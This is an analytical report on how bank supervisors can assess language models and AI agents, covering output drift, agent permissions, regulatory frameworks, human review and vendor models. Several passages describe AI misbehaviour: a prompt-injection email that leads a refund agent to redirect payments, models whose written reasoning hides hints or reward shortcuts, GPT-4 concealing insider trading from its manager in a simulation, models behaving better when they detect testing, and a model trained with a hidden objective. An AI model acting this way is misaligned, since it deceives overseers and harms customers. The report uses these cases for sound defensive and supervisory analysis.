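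Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) found the same problem on financial tasks in *LLM Output Drift*. At a temperature of zero, two small models gave identical outputs every time, but the largest model they tested was consistent in only 12.5% of runs. They ran it only a few times, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 3.5% to 36%. A small model that always gives the same answer may still be wrong every time.

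Much of this variation is harmless. Two summaries of a complaint can use different words and be equally good. The variation matters when one summary mentions that the customer has lost their job and the other leaves it out, or when it changes a decision. If the agent would offer a certain borrower a payment plan in 90% of runs, five runs would all agree only 59% of the time (0.9⁵ + 0.1⁵). Two borrowers in the same position could be treated differently by chance, and a validator who ran each test case once would probably never notice. The validator should run each case several times and report how often the decision changed.

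Variation also weakens the replay test described earlier, in which the bank reran 200 old decisions and 198 matched. If a language model's new reply doesn't match the stored one, the record may be faulty, or the model may have answered the same prompt differently. The stored reply is the only reliable evidence of what the customer received, so the bank has to keep it, along with the full prompt, any documents the system looked up, the model version and the settings.

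### One model, many uses and no answer key

The loan model appears once in the bank's inventory, with one purpose, but a single language model might summarise complaints, draft letters, search internal policies and write code. Good results on one of these tasks are weak evidence of how well the model does the others.

Even within one use, the wording of the instructions can matter as much as the model. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, Bowen, Price and colleagues (2024) took real US mortgage applications, varied the applicant's stated race and credit score, and asked language models whether to approve each one. With OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, Black applicants needed credit scores about 120 points higher than white applicants to reach the same approval rate. When the researchers added an instruction to use no bias, the gap in approvals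 almost disappeared.

The experiment, run on models that are now old, shows how much can depend on one sentence, though not that any lender made decisions this way. A member of staff could delete that sentence in a few seconds without changing the model's version number, so the bank should approve and track the whole combination of model, instructions and reference documents for each use, and retest when any of them changes.

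Testing is harder too, because there is rarely one right answer to compare with. A prediction of default can be checked against what happened to the loan, but a complaint has many acceptable summaries. A summary can also be accurate and still omit the most important fact. Banks usually write a marking scheme, which might require the summary to give the cause of the complaint, the remedy the customer wants and any sign of hardship. People can mark a few hundred summaries this way, but for larger numbers the bank may use another language model.

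The marker makes mistakes as well, and they can swamp the result. Say that 2% of the summaries are bad, and that the marker fails 90% of the bad ones but also 5% of the good ones. It would report a failure rate of 6.7% (0.90 × 2% + 0.05 × 98%), more than three times the true figure. An analyst who knows how often the marker errs can correct for this:

true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

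Here that gives (6.7% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%), or 2%. But the result is sensitive to the false alarm rate. If that rate were 6% instead of 5%, the same reported figure would imply a true rate of only 0.8%. A supervisor who receives a failure rate from an automated marker should ask how many of the marker's verdicts people checked, and how often they disagreed with it.

### An agent's behaviour depends on what it can reach

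The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, describes agents as autonomous systems that can plan, reason and carry out complex goals made up of several tasks. This description comes from its June 2026 consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*.

An agent's tools, such as a connection to the payments system, and its permissions to use them determine what it can do. With read-only access to accounts, the payment-plan agent could at worst give bad advice, but the same model making the same mistake could alter thousands of loans if it had permission to change instalments. A bank that reviews an agent only when the model changes would miss this added risk, because an administrator can grant the new permission without changing the model.

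Permissions that look reasonable separately can be dangerous together. Suppose an agent is allowed to read customers' emails, update the account details for refunds, and send refunds of up to £500. A fraudster could send an email telling the agent to replace the account details and issue a refund, and the agent might do it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents against such attacks in several settings, including a simulated bank account. The attacks succeeded against the best agents of the time in under 25% of cases, and adding a separate program to detect attacks cut this to 8%. Newer agents may resist better. But at 8%, a fraudster who sent 1,000 such emails could expect about 80 to work, for a total of £40,000 at £500 each if nothing else stopped the refunds. The £500 limit therefore gives little protection unless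 there is also a limit on total daily refunds.

Mistakes also become more likely as tasks get longer. If an agent takes 20 steps and gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the whole task without a mistake only 82% of the time. Some agents notice and repair their errors, but others carry them forward. An agent that misreads a borrower's monthly income as £3,200 when it is £2,300 could do everything after that correctly and still set up a plan the borrower can't afford.

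An agent's final message is also a poor record of what happened. The agent may tell the borrower that the plan is in place when the update failed. The bank needs a log of every tool request the agent made, what the tool returned, and which permission allowed the action. It should also compare the agent's messages with the actual accounts.

### What the OCC tells its examiners to consider

The April 2026 guidance on model risk leaves out generative and agentic AI, as Sullivan & Cromwell note. The OCC filled part of this gap on 4 November with Bulletin 2026-54, a framework for examiners on "Super Intelligence", its term for AI. The framework covers AI in ordinary banking, including lending decisions, payments, fraud detection and customer service. The OCC used AI to help prepare the text, which a person then reviewed and approved.

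The OCC groups sixteen components, such as testing, data governance and vendor risk, under six pillars. Some components belong to more than one pillar. Cybersecurity, for instance, comes under both control and resilience. The right-hand column applies each pillar to the payment-plan agent.

| Pillar | What examiners consider | Example for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the bank permits | May spread arrears over 12 months; may not write off debt |
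| Risk | What follows if an output or action is unfit | Borrowers agree to plans they can't afford |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | No access to refund details; staff approve plans above £5,000 |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | Head of collections, who receives weekly results |
| Resilience | How the bank detects, contains and recovers from failure | A switch that stops the agent, and staff who can take over |
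| Assurance | Evidence that the controls still work | Monthly attempts to make the agent exceed its limits |

The framework illustrates how a bank might sort its uses of AI into risk tiers, based on the potential consequences, how much agency the bank has given the system, and the degree of human oversight. These factors matter more than technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafting. Knight Capital's order router would fit the description of the simple agent well. Morrison Foerster lists other factors a bank could weigh, including whether an action is reversible, how sensitive the data are, and how far the system's permissions extend.

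Counting human oversight in the rating can put an agent in too low a tier. A bank might put the payment-plan agent in a lower tier because staff approve its larger plans. If those staff approve everything, their approval doesn't justify the lower tier, and the bank will test and monitor the agent too little to find out. To avoid this, an examiner could ask how the bank would rate the agent if nobody reviewed its actions, and then ask for evidence that the reviews make a difference.

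The framework is more specific about documentation than the April guidance. Before deployment and after a material change, a bank may record what a system should do, what it should not do, who or what may start it, which data and systems it can access, what actions it can take, and when a person must review or suspend it. The wording "who or what" is useful because one agent can start another. The bank's inventory may then link these limits to the system's owner, origin, autonomy and monitoring arrangements. The OCC also extends data governance to the data these systems create, such as prompts, outputs and logs.

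A bank may match its monitoring to a system's consequences, autonomy, expected variability and rate of change, and watch some systems in real time. A quarterly report would be far too slow for the payment-plan agent. If the agent normally sets up 40 plans an hour and suddenly sets up 400, software should pause it within minutes and alert someone.

The framework's suggestions are optional. Almost all of them use "may" or "could", and the OCC states that the framework sets no expectations for banks, not even that they use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). The OCC still expects banks to operate safely and lawfully. As with a missing model inventory, an examiner who finds no record of an agent's permissions would have to show that running the agent without that record is unsafe.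 The framework's practical value is as a list of questions, like the one state regulators published in September, which Pape (2026) describes in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*.

### What other authorities say about agents

Singapore has gone further than the United States. Its supervisor, MAS, issued final guidelines on AI risk management on 7 October 2026. They cover every financial institution and every kind of AI, including agents, and the requirements on oversight and risk management take effect a year later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Breaking a guideline is not an offence, but MAS can consider a breach when it assesses a firm, so its supervisors have more to rely on than OCC examiners do.

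MAS has also worked with firms on practical tools. A toolkit from March covers traditional, generative and agentic AI and includes a detailed handbook (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector*, 2026). In July, MAS and a group of banks and technology companies published a white paper, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime*, or SAFR (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance*, 2026). According to Fintech News Singapore, SAFR covers how agents get authority for their actions, when human oversight begins, and what the firm records about consequential decisions.

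"Runtime" means while the agent is working, and runtime checks are the most promising part of the idea. Documents describe what an agent should do, while a runtime check sits between the agent and its tools and tests each action before it happens. If the payment-plan agent tried to send a refund to an account that someone had changed that morning, the check could hold the payment, alert a member of staff and record why. This would prevent the loss and give a supervisor a record of observed behaviour that doesn't rely on the agent's own reports. However, the check can only enforce rules that somebody thought to write, and SAFR is so far an industry proposal without published results.

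UK authorities rely mostly on rules they wrote before agents became common, chiefly the PRA's principles on model risk. A bank could satisfy all of those principles without reducing the danger that many firms' agents might react the same way at once, which worried the Bank of England in November.

Hong Kong's main guidance on generative AI dates from 2024 and puts more weight on human review. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority told banks to keep a person in control of decisions during the early stages of using generative AI with customers. The Securities and Futures Commission, which supervises brokers and fund managers, treats investment recommendations from a language model as a high-risk use and expects a person to check them before they reach the client. This guidance suits a chatbot better than an agent that takes hundreds of small actions an hour.

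After a June consultation, the FSB published a report in October that sets out 12 sound practices (Lai (2026), in *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*). In the consultation version, the FSB suggested that firms adopt more explainable AI where feasible, use compensating controls where it isn't, and match human oversight to the risk, autonomy and complexity of each use. It described the practices as a menu and said they were not an international standard.

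### Does a model's stated reasoning show how it reached its answer?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. The model generates this text too, and may leave out whatever changed the answer. A bank that treats the text as the explanation of a decision, because it is in plain English and comes with every case, may therefore miss the real reason.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's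 R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so length was not a sign of honesty. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model in six settings where a shortcut would earn a high score. The model learned to use the shortcut more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six settings it mentioned this in under 2% of cases.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested models in conditions closer to normal use. They asked whether X was bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y was bigger than X. Some models answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, did this about 13% of the time, compared with 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned before answering.

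Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore does badly on one test and very well on the other. The first test counts only cases where a hint changed the answer, while the second looks for contradictions in responses to ordinary questions, most of which contain nothing to hide. So a vendor's claim that its model's reasoning is "99% faithful" means little unless the vendor says how it measured that. The models in both studies are also nearly two years old, and a bank would need to test the model it uses.

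Stated reasoning can still be valuable. *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023) describes a simulation in which OpenAI's GPT-4 managed a stock portfolio and received an insider tip about a merger. GPT-4 often traded on the tip and consistently hid the real reason in its reports to its manager. The private reasoning it wrote before acting did refer to the tip, so an auditor would have found the problem by reading that reasoning but not from the reports alone.

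If a model's written reasoning reveals an improper motive, a supervisor has strong grounds for an investigation. Reasoning that looks proper is only weak evidence that the motive was proper, because models often leave things out of it.

US law requires the reasons on a refusal notice to be accurate, so a bank needs to test the reason a language model gives. It can do this as it would for other models, by changing the relevant fact and running the case again, but it has to repeat the runs because the answers vary. Suppose a language model recommends refusing an applicant in 160 of 200 runs and gives unstable income as the reason. The bank edits the file to show a steady income and runs it another 200 times. If the model still recommends refusal in 156 runs, the rate has fallen from 80% to 78%. The standard error of that difference is about 4 percentage points, so the bank has no evidence that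 income affected the result. If refusals fall to 60, income clearly mattered.

The hint test also adapts easily to lending. A validator could add an irrelevant remark to some files, for example that the branch manager likes the applicant, and check whether the recommendations change and, if so, whether the reasoning mentions the remark.

### How rare failures escape testing

A bank may test its complaints system on 1,000 cases and find no serious failures. This sounds reassuring, but the result is consistent with thousands of failures once the system is in wide use. If the system fails at a rate p, and the tests are independent, the chance that n tests all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce such a result only 5% of the time:

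(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

| Tests without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

The true rate may be far lower than these limits, but 1,000 clean tests can't rule out 3,000 failures in a million. Running 1,000 tests is also unlikely to reveal a rare but serious fault. If the system fails once in 10,000 uses, 1,000 tests have less than a 10% chance of catching a failure, yet a bank with a million complaints and queries a year should expect about 100.

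Test cases are often less independent than they look. A developer might write 50 complaints and produce 20 versions of each by changing names and amounts. If the versions of one complaint always succeed or fail together, the bank has effectively run only 50 tests, and even if they all pass, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as nearly 6%. A supervisor can't tell from the results whether the cases were independent, so they have to ask how the bank created them.

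The bank can sometimes run hundreds of thousands of tests, but it usually needs fewer if it concentrates on the situations where failure is most likely. Suppose it worries about messages from recently bereaved customers, which make up 1% of the total. If it runs 1,000 independent tests on such messages without a failure, the highest plausible failure rate for that group is 0.3%, so the group should account for no more than about 30 failures per million messages overall. A general test would need about 100,000 cases to include 1,000 from bereaved customers. Targeted tests do not measure the risk from dangers that nobody thought of.

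The calculation also assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use. Some language models show signs of detecting when they are being tested, so they may behave better in tests than with customers. More tests of the same kind would not fix this, since the model could detect those too. Banks can make tests harder to detect by building them from real cases, but live use gives better evidence. A bank can start with a small group of customers, record everything the system does, and compare the failure rate with the one from testing.

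Reading a random sample of live conversations can also miss rare failures. If the system fails in one of every 10,000 conversations, a random sample of 2,000 has only an 18% chance of including a failure. The bank could instead use a second AI system to flag suspicious conversations. If it flagged 10,000 out of a million, including 80 of the 100 with failures, staff who read 2,000 of the flagged conversations at random would find about 16 failures. The FSB's June report moves towards using AI to monitor AI because people can review only a limited number of cases, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*.

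The 20 failures that the second system missed would be almost impossible to find in the remaining 990,000 conversations. The bank can estimate how many failures the system misses by planting known ones and counting how many it flags. The bank should also be wary of using the same underlying model to write responses and to check them, because the model may not flag the kinds of misleading statements it writes.

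### What human review catches

Banks often answer worries about AI by promising that a person will check its work. The OCC's framework, as Morrison Foerster summarise it, distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves each output or action before it takes effect, from a human on the loop, who watches the system and has both the authority and the practical ability to step in. Knight Capital's case shows why practical ability matters. Its staff were watching while the firm's router sent millions of orders, and they made the problem worse.

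In May 2026, officials at the Bank of England and the FSB questioned the first arrangement, suggesting that retaining overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*). There are good reasons to agree with them.

One difficulty with human review is volume. If staff spent two minutes reviewing each of a million conversations a year, the work would take about 33,000 hours, or the time of roughly 20 full-time employees. With one error in every 333 conversations, each employee would see an error about every day and a half and approve everything else, which makes it hard to stay alert.

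People also tend to trust AI systems. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment for the European Commission's research centre in which 1,400 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany made lending or hiring decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. This matters to conduct supervisors because preventing unfair decisions is one of the main things banks promise human review will do.

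Experience only partly protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess breast scans with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were right about 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. Lending is different work, but these radiologists were trained for the task and probably took more care over it than a clerk with two minutes per file would.

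Review can even increase the number of errors when the system is already accurate. Suppose that 3,000 of a million outputs are wrong. The loan reviewers in the earlier sample report caught 11 of 50 planted errors, or 22%. At that rate, staff would catch 660 of the 3,000 errors and miss 2,340. If they also wrongly changed just 1% of the correct outputs, they would add about 10,000 errors, making the total about four times as high as it would be without review. The errors they catch may be much more serious than the ones they introduce, but a bank should measure both.

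Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found a similar pattern in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, which pools results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat both when the people alone were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI when the AI was better. Human review therefore makes most sense where the reviewer has knowledge that the system lacks.

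A sensible arrangement for the payment-plan agent would keep human approval for the few decisions that are costly or hard to undo, such as plans above £5,000 or cases where the borrower mentions illness. The reviewer would speak to the borrower and write down a view before seeing the agent's proposal, which makes it harder to simply agree with the agent. For the thousands of smaller plans, fixed limits, runtime checks and easy reversal would probably protect borrowers better than a person clicking "approve".

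Accountability affects who has a reason to look for errors, although it does not catch them by itself. If the clerk who approved a plan takes the blame when it goes wrong, the bank's managers can leave a weak process in place. A head of collections who is answerable for every plan the agent makes, reviewed or not, has good reason to find out how many planted errors the reviewers miss.

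## What can be known about a model bought from a vendor?

The head of collections is responsible for an agent whose language model belongs to another company. The bank wrote the instructions and set the permissions, but it cannot see the model's code or training data, and the supplier decides when to change the model. A small lender that buys its credit scores is in much the same position. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that firms generally have to meet the rules on model risk even for models that someone else provides. Firms often have to buy a language model because few have the money or computing power to develop one.

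### How well firms understand the AI they use

In 2024, a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA asked firms to describe their "understanding of the AI technologies implemented in their operations", including both those they had built and those they had bought. Of the firms that used AI or planned to within three years, 46% reported a partial understanding and 34% a complete one. The regulators attributed the partial understanding largely to third-party models.

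The question covered all of a firm's AI at once, so the result doesn't prove that half of firms don't understand the AI they buy, although people often cite it as proof. A firm that knew its own ten models thoroughly and its one bought model badly could fairly have answered "partial". It is perhaps more surprising that 34% reported complete understanding, because foundation models, the large general-purpose kind that includes language models, already made up 17% of uses, and nobody completely understands those.

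In the 2026 survey, only 24% of firms said they understood their bought systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's own assurances, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of Financial Times reporting. The 24% can't be compared with the earlier 34% because the questions differed.

The share of firms' AI systems that come from third parties rose from 17% in 2022 to 33% in 2024 and 39% in 2026. DIGIT reports that among systems firms rate as highly material, the share rose from 35% to 53% in the last two years. In 2024, third parties supplied 64% of the AI systems used in risk and compliance, so some of the staff who are supposed to catch problems elsewhere in a firm depend on systems they cannot inspect.

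### Three rules and two banks

The Federal Reserve and the other US agencies accept that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methods, but they apply the same principles to vendor models as to models a bank builds itself. Someone inside or outside the bank should validate the model. Sound practice includes understanding the model's design and development data, which the vendor may withhold. It also includes monitoring the model and comparing its outputs with outcomes, and a bank that cannot examine the design and data has to rely on these checks.

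Japan's Financial Services Agency concedes that validation may have to use the best available information, according to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues. The United Arab Emirates treats a bought model as unfit for purpose if the firm does not fully understand it.

Suppose a small bank buys a credit score and makes 3,000 loans a year, of which it expects 3%, or 90, to default. Even if borrowers default independently, the standard deviation is about 9, so 72 to 108 defaults would be consistent with a correct estimate. The bank might not know after a full year that the estimate was wrong by a fifth. If 300 of the borrowers are under 25, it would expect nine of them to default, and even 14 defaults would not clearly show a problem. The vendor may have results for three million loans and could detect a 1% error in the expected number of defaults, but most of those borrowers are other lenders' customers.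 The bank should ask for the vendor's results on borrowers like its own, and use its own figures to catch large errors.

The small bank may also be unable to test how changing one fact about an applicant affects the score. Vendors often calculate scores from their own files on real people, so the bank cannot submit an invented applicant.

A large bank whose software sends prompts to a language model and receives replies through an interface can submit as many invented cases as it can afford. Staff still have to mark the replies, but the bank may learn more about how the model behaves in one use than a small bank ever learns about a much simpler score.

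The US guidance normally covers neither bank, because the small one is probably below the $30 billion guideline and the large one's model is generative. Their examiners therefore have little specific guidance on vendor models.

The Japanese approach would let both banks go ahead. Its weakness is that the supplier decides what information is available, and the less it discloses, the less the bank can validate. A supervisor could deal with this by asking what the bank requested, what the supplier refused, and whether a competitor would have provided it.

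Under the UAE's rule, the small bank would have to persuade the vendor to disclose how its score works or build its own score from about 90 defaults a year, which would probably predict worse. The rule gives vendors of simple, open scorecards an advantage, which a supervisor might welcome. Read literally, the rule would bar the large bank from using any language model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that even when a model's weights (the internal numbers set in training) are published, its future behaviour is hard to assess. The rule becomes workable if "fully understood" means that the bank has enough evidence about how the model behaves in a particular use. That is close to the American position, except that a bank without the evidence would have to stop using the model.

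### What each level of access can show

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box access, where an assessor can only send queries and see the replies, from white-box access to the model's weights and internal calculations. It also describes "outside-the-box" access to information such as the training data, the design documents and the developer's own test results. The table adds a level below black-box access for the small bank's position.

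| Access | What an assessor can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for real customers | Whether past scores matched outcomes | How the score would treat anyone else |
| Queries | How the model behaves on the cases tried | Rare failures, and often the cause of known ones |
| Documents and data | Whether the design suits the use, and where to test | Whether the documents describe the live version |
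| Weights and internals | What a small model does in every case; more of a large model's hidden faults | Whether borrowers will repay, and how staff will use the output |

The advantage of seeing the internals is clearest for a credit model built from decision trees. A supervisor might want to be sure that an extra missed payment never lowers anyone's estimated risk. An assessor who can only query the model could try 3,000 random pairs of applicants who differ only by one missed payment and find no exception. Up to 0.1% of such pairs could still break the rule, by the calculation used earlier for rare failures. If the assessor has access to the trees, software can check every branch and determine whether the rule always holds.

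Nobody can check a language model's billions of weights in this way, but having them still helps an assessor. Casper and colleagues explain that someone with the weights can search much more efficiently for inputs that cause failures, and can retrain the model slightly to see whether unwanted behaviour returns. An assessor who can only query the model will find it hard to tell which component caused a failure, or whether a repair removed the fault or only hid it.

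In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal of pleasing the automated graders used in training, even where users would object. Four teams then investigated the model without being told the goal. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found it, and the one that could only send queries did not. The evidence is limited to one model and four teams, and it can't show whether the weights or the data mattered more because the successful teams had both. Still, it suggests that supervisors should hesitate to accept a bank's assurance that it tested a model thoroughly if the bank could only send queries and the concern is something the supplier's training may have hidden.

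For most supervisory questions, the bank needs less than this. To find out whether the payment-plan agent offers unaffordable plans, the bank needs queries, realistic cases and logs. Documents help it choose the cases. For example, if the supplier's records show that the model was trained on little text about British benefits, the bank knows to test cases involving borrowers who live on benefits.

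### What the EU requires suppliers to disclose

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models to document them. The Commission's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its first chapter includes a standard documentation form, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think partly mitigates the problem of secretive suppliers.

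How much someone learns from the form depends on who they are. "Downstream providers", the firms that build the model into their own AI systems, receive information such as the model's intended tasks, its acceptable uses, the formats it accepts and the general type and origin of its training data. The Commission's AI Office can ask for more, including the main design choices in training and the computing power used. National authorities must request this further information through the AI Office. The public gets only a summary of the training content.

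The large bank should count as a downstream provider because it built its own agent on the bought model. Suppliers that signed the code have also promised to answer reasonable requests from such firms for more information, normally within 14 days. If the bank had bought a finished chatbot from a software company, that company would receive the documents, and the bank would have to negotiate for them. The code does not help the small bank because a credit-scoring model is not a general-purpose model. The small bank must wait until December 2027, when the Act's rules on high-risk systems will require the vendor to supply instructions that state the system's accuracy and known limitations.

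Meta declined to sign, although the Act's duties still apply to it. More importantly for a supervisor, the form describes a model that thousands of firms use for different purposes, so a bank can learn from it that the training data included public web pages, but not how often the model overlooks a borrower's illness.

### When the supplier changes the model

A vendor can replace the model version a bank tested, even if the bank changes nothing. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). Its accuracy at telling whether a number is prime fell from 84% to 51%. The share of its programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the later version added formatting marks around the code. A person would barely notice those marks, but they could stop a bank's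 software from reading the reply.

The study shows that a product's behaviour can change a great deal within three months while its name stays the same. However, both versions tested are long obsolete, and prime numbers have little relevance to a bank's work.

Many suppliers now offer fixed versions, so a bank can choose a dated release instead of whatever is newest. This prevents most silent updates, but the supplier may still change the safety filters or the servers around the model. Suppliers also retire old versions, often within a year or two, and the bank then has to repeat its validation on the supplier's timetable.

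The bank can check for changes in the model by sending it the same test cases every week. Suppose that 460 of 500 answers were right last week and 440 are right now. The totals alone are weak evidence that the model has changed. But if 30 cases went from right to wrong and only ten went from wrong to right, chance is an unlikely explanation, because random variation should produce roughly equal numbers of each. The bank should therefore compare the answers case by case. It should also withhold the test cases from the vendor, which might otherwise train the model on them.

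The small bank's problem is simpler but could have larger consequences. Suppose it refuses anyone who scores below 620, and the vendor releases a new version that scores everyone 15 points higher. People who would have scored 605 to 619 now pass. If there are 240 of them a year and 9% default, the bank should expect about 22 more defaults a year beyond its usual 90. That is close to the normal yearly variation, so the bank might not recognise the cause for a long time. Running both versions on the same applicants for a few weeks before the switch would reveal the difference immediately, but the bank can do this only if the vendor warns it and keeps the old version available.

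### What a contract can secure

A bank's right to a warning usually depends on its contract with the supplier. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, sets minimum terms for contracts between financial firms and technology suppliers. If a service supports a critical or important function, the contract must let the firm and its supervisor inspect and audit the supplier, and must require the supplier to report developments that could materially affect its ability to provide the agreed service.

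A language model that starts giving worse answers may still meet every agreed target for speed and availability, so the bank shouldn't rely on contract terms based on those targets. The contract should define a change to include new weights, filters, training data and score scales, and require notice of each. For the loan decisions in the examples, three months' notice and a period when both versions are available would be reasonable. The bank also needs the supplier to report known faults, keep its records for as long as customers can complain, and help the bank move to another product if the contract ends.

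A right to audit the supplier may also reveal little about how the model behaves. Under DORA, the parties can agree on other forms of assurance if an inspection would affect the rights of the supplier's other clients, and in practice this may mean a certificate. A security certificate shows that an auditor checked who can enter the data centre, but provides no evidence about whether the model treats two similar borrowers alike.

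Large banks can negotiate these terms, but a small bank may have to accept a standard contract. Several small banks could share the cost of one auditor, which would also save the vendor from answering the same questions repeatedly. A supervisor who sees many banks accept the same weak clause could raise it with the vendor or the whole industry, since no single bank can fix it.

### Powers over critical suppliers

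Supervisors traditionally reach suppliers only through the firms they supervise. Crisanto and colleagues argued in 2024 that the concentration of cloud and AI services in a few technology companies strengthened the case for overseeing those companies directly. In the UK's 2026 survey, three suppliers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships firms reported, up from 73% of named cloud providers two years earlier.

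Under DORA, the European supervisory authorities designate and oversee critical technology suppliers. They named the first 19 in November 2025. They can demand information, inspect premises and make recommendations. A supplier that refuses to provide information or allow an inspection faces daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. Suppliers can decline a recommendation if they explain why, but national supervisors can, as a last resort, require financial firms to stop using the service.

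The UK designated its first critical third parties in July 2026: the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle (Claims Journal, *UK to Regulate Cloud Service Providers Microsoft, Google And Others*, 2026). The Treasury added five more in November, including BlackRock and Bloomberg (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026). The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA jointly oversee these suppliers and can gather information, commission expert reviews, give directions and, in serious cases, restrict a supplier's business with financial firms. The regulators' rules also require critical suppliers to manage changes to their most important services systematically.

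The November additions may matter more for models than the first four. BlackRock sells risk analysis and Bloomberg sells price estimates, so an error in their calculations could harm a client even when their systems are running normally. But both regimes mainly aim to keep services available, so an overseer could learn how quickly a supplier recovers from an outage without learning whether its model misjudges self-employed borrowers.

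Banks are still responsible for vetting designated suppliers, managing the risks and planning for failure, according to International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*. The Treasury chooses suppliers for the list because of the damage their failure could do, so being listed does not show that a supplier is good.

### The suppliers' case for secrecy

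Suppliers have some good reasons to withhold information. A competitor who obtained a credit-scoring formula could quickly copy years of work. Fraudsters who knew a fraud model's thresholds could keep every payment just below them. Training data may contain personal information. Anyone who steals a language model's weights can remove its safeguards.

Even query access can reveal more than a supplier intends. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used ordinary queries to recover one complete layer from each of two small OpenAI models, for under $20 each. One layer is far from a working copy, but the result makes it easier to understand why suppliers are cautious about giving hundreds of banks deeper access.

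These are mostly arguments against publication, which supervisors do not need. Casper and colleagues suggest that assessors could work at the developer's premises, or test the model's internals through a controlled interface without copying the weights. Supervisors already handle confidential material, including banks' own capital models. EU law also provides a way to weigh trade secrets against a customer's right to reasons, as the Dun & Bradstreet case showed.

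The argument about gaming is strong for fraud detection but weaker for credit. If borrowers pay down their card balances because they learn that doing so improves their score, most lenders should be pleased. A supplier could also explain the factors without revealing exact thresholds. The cost of answering every client separately is a fair objection. One independent assessment shared among clients would largely meet it, provided the supplier did not choose the assessor or edit the findings.

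Some suppliers will still refuse to disclose information about their models. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues expect that firms may have to limit language models to low-risk uses because they don't know how the models were trained. The large bank could reasonably let such a model draft complaint summaries, which staff can check against the original letters, but keep it out of decisions about who gets a loan.

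## How can a supervisor check model behaviour for itself?

Supervisors can pick their own loan files, put their own test cases through a model, or compare how several banks' models treat the same borrower, so they do not have to rely on what a bank or its supplier chooses to disclose. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that US examiners already have some of the tools they need. The table compares five tools.

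| Method | What the supervisor asks for | What it can reveal | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| File samples and interviews | A list of every decision, then full records for the ones it picks | Whether staff and systems did what the documents describe | Examiners' time |
| Independent review | A report by an outside expert with access to code and data | The cause of a problem that examiners cannot trace | High fees, and months of waiting |
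| Incident reports | Prompt notice of failures and their causes | Faults that nobody thought to test for | Little, but firms report only what they notice |
| Test cases | Outputs for cases that the supervisor wrote | How the model treats situations that are rare in the files | A safe way to run cases through the live version |
| Data from many firms | The same figures or outputs from each firm | Outliers, and behaviour that firms share | Work for every firm, and common definitions |

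### Files, interviews and outside experts

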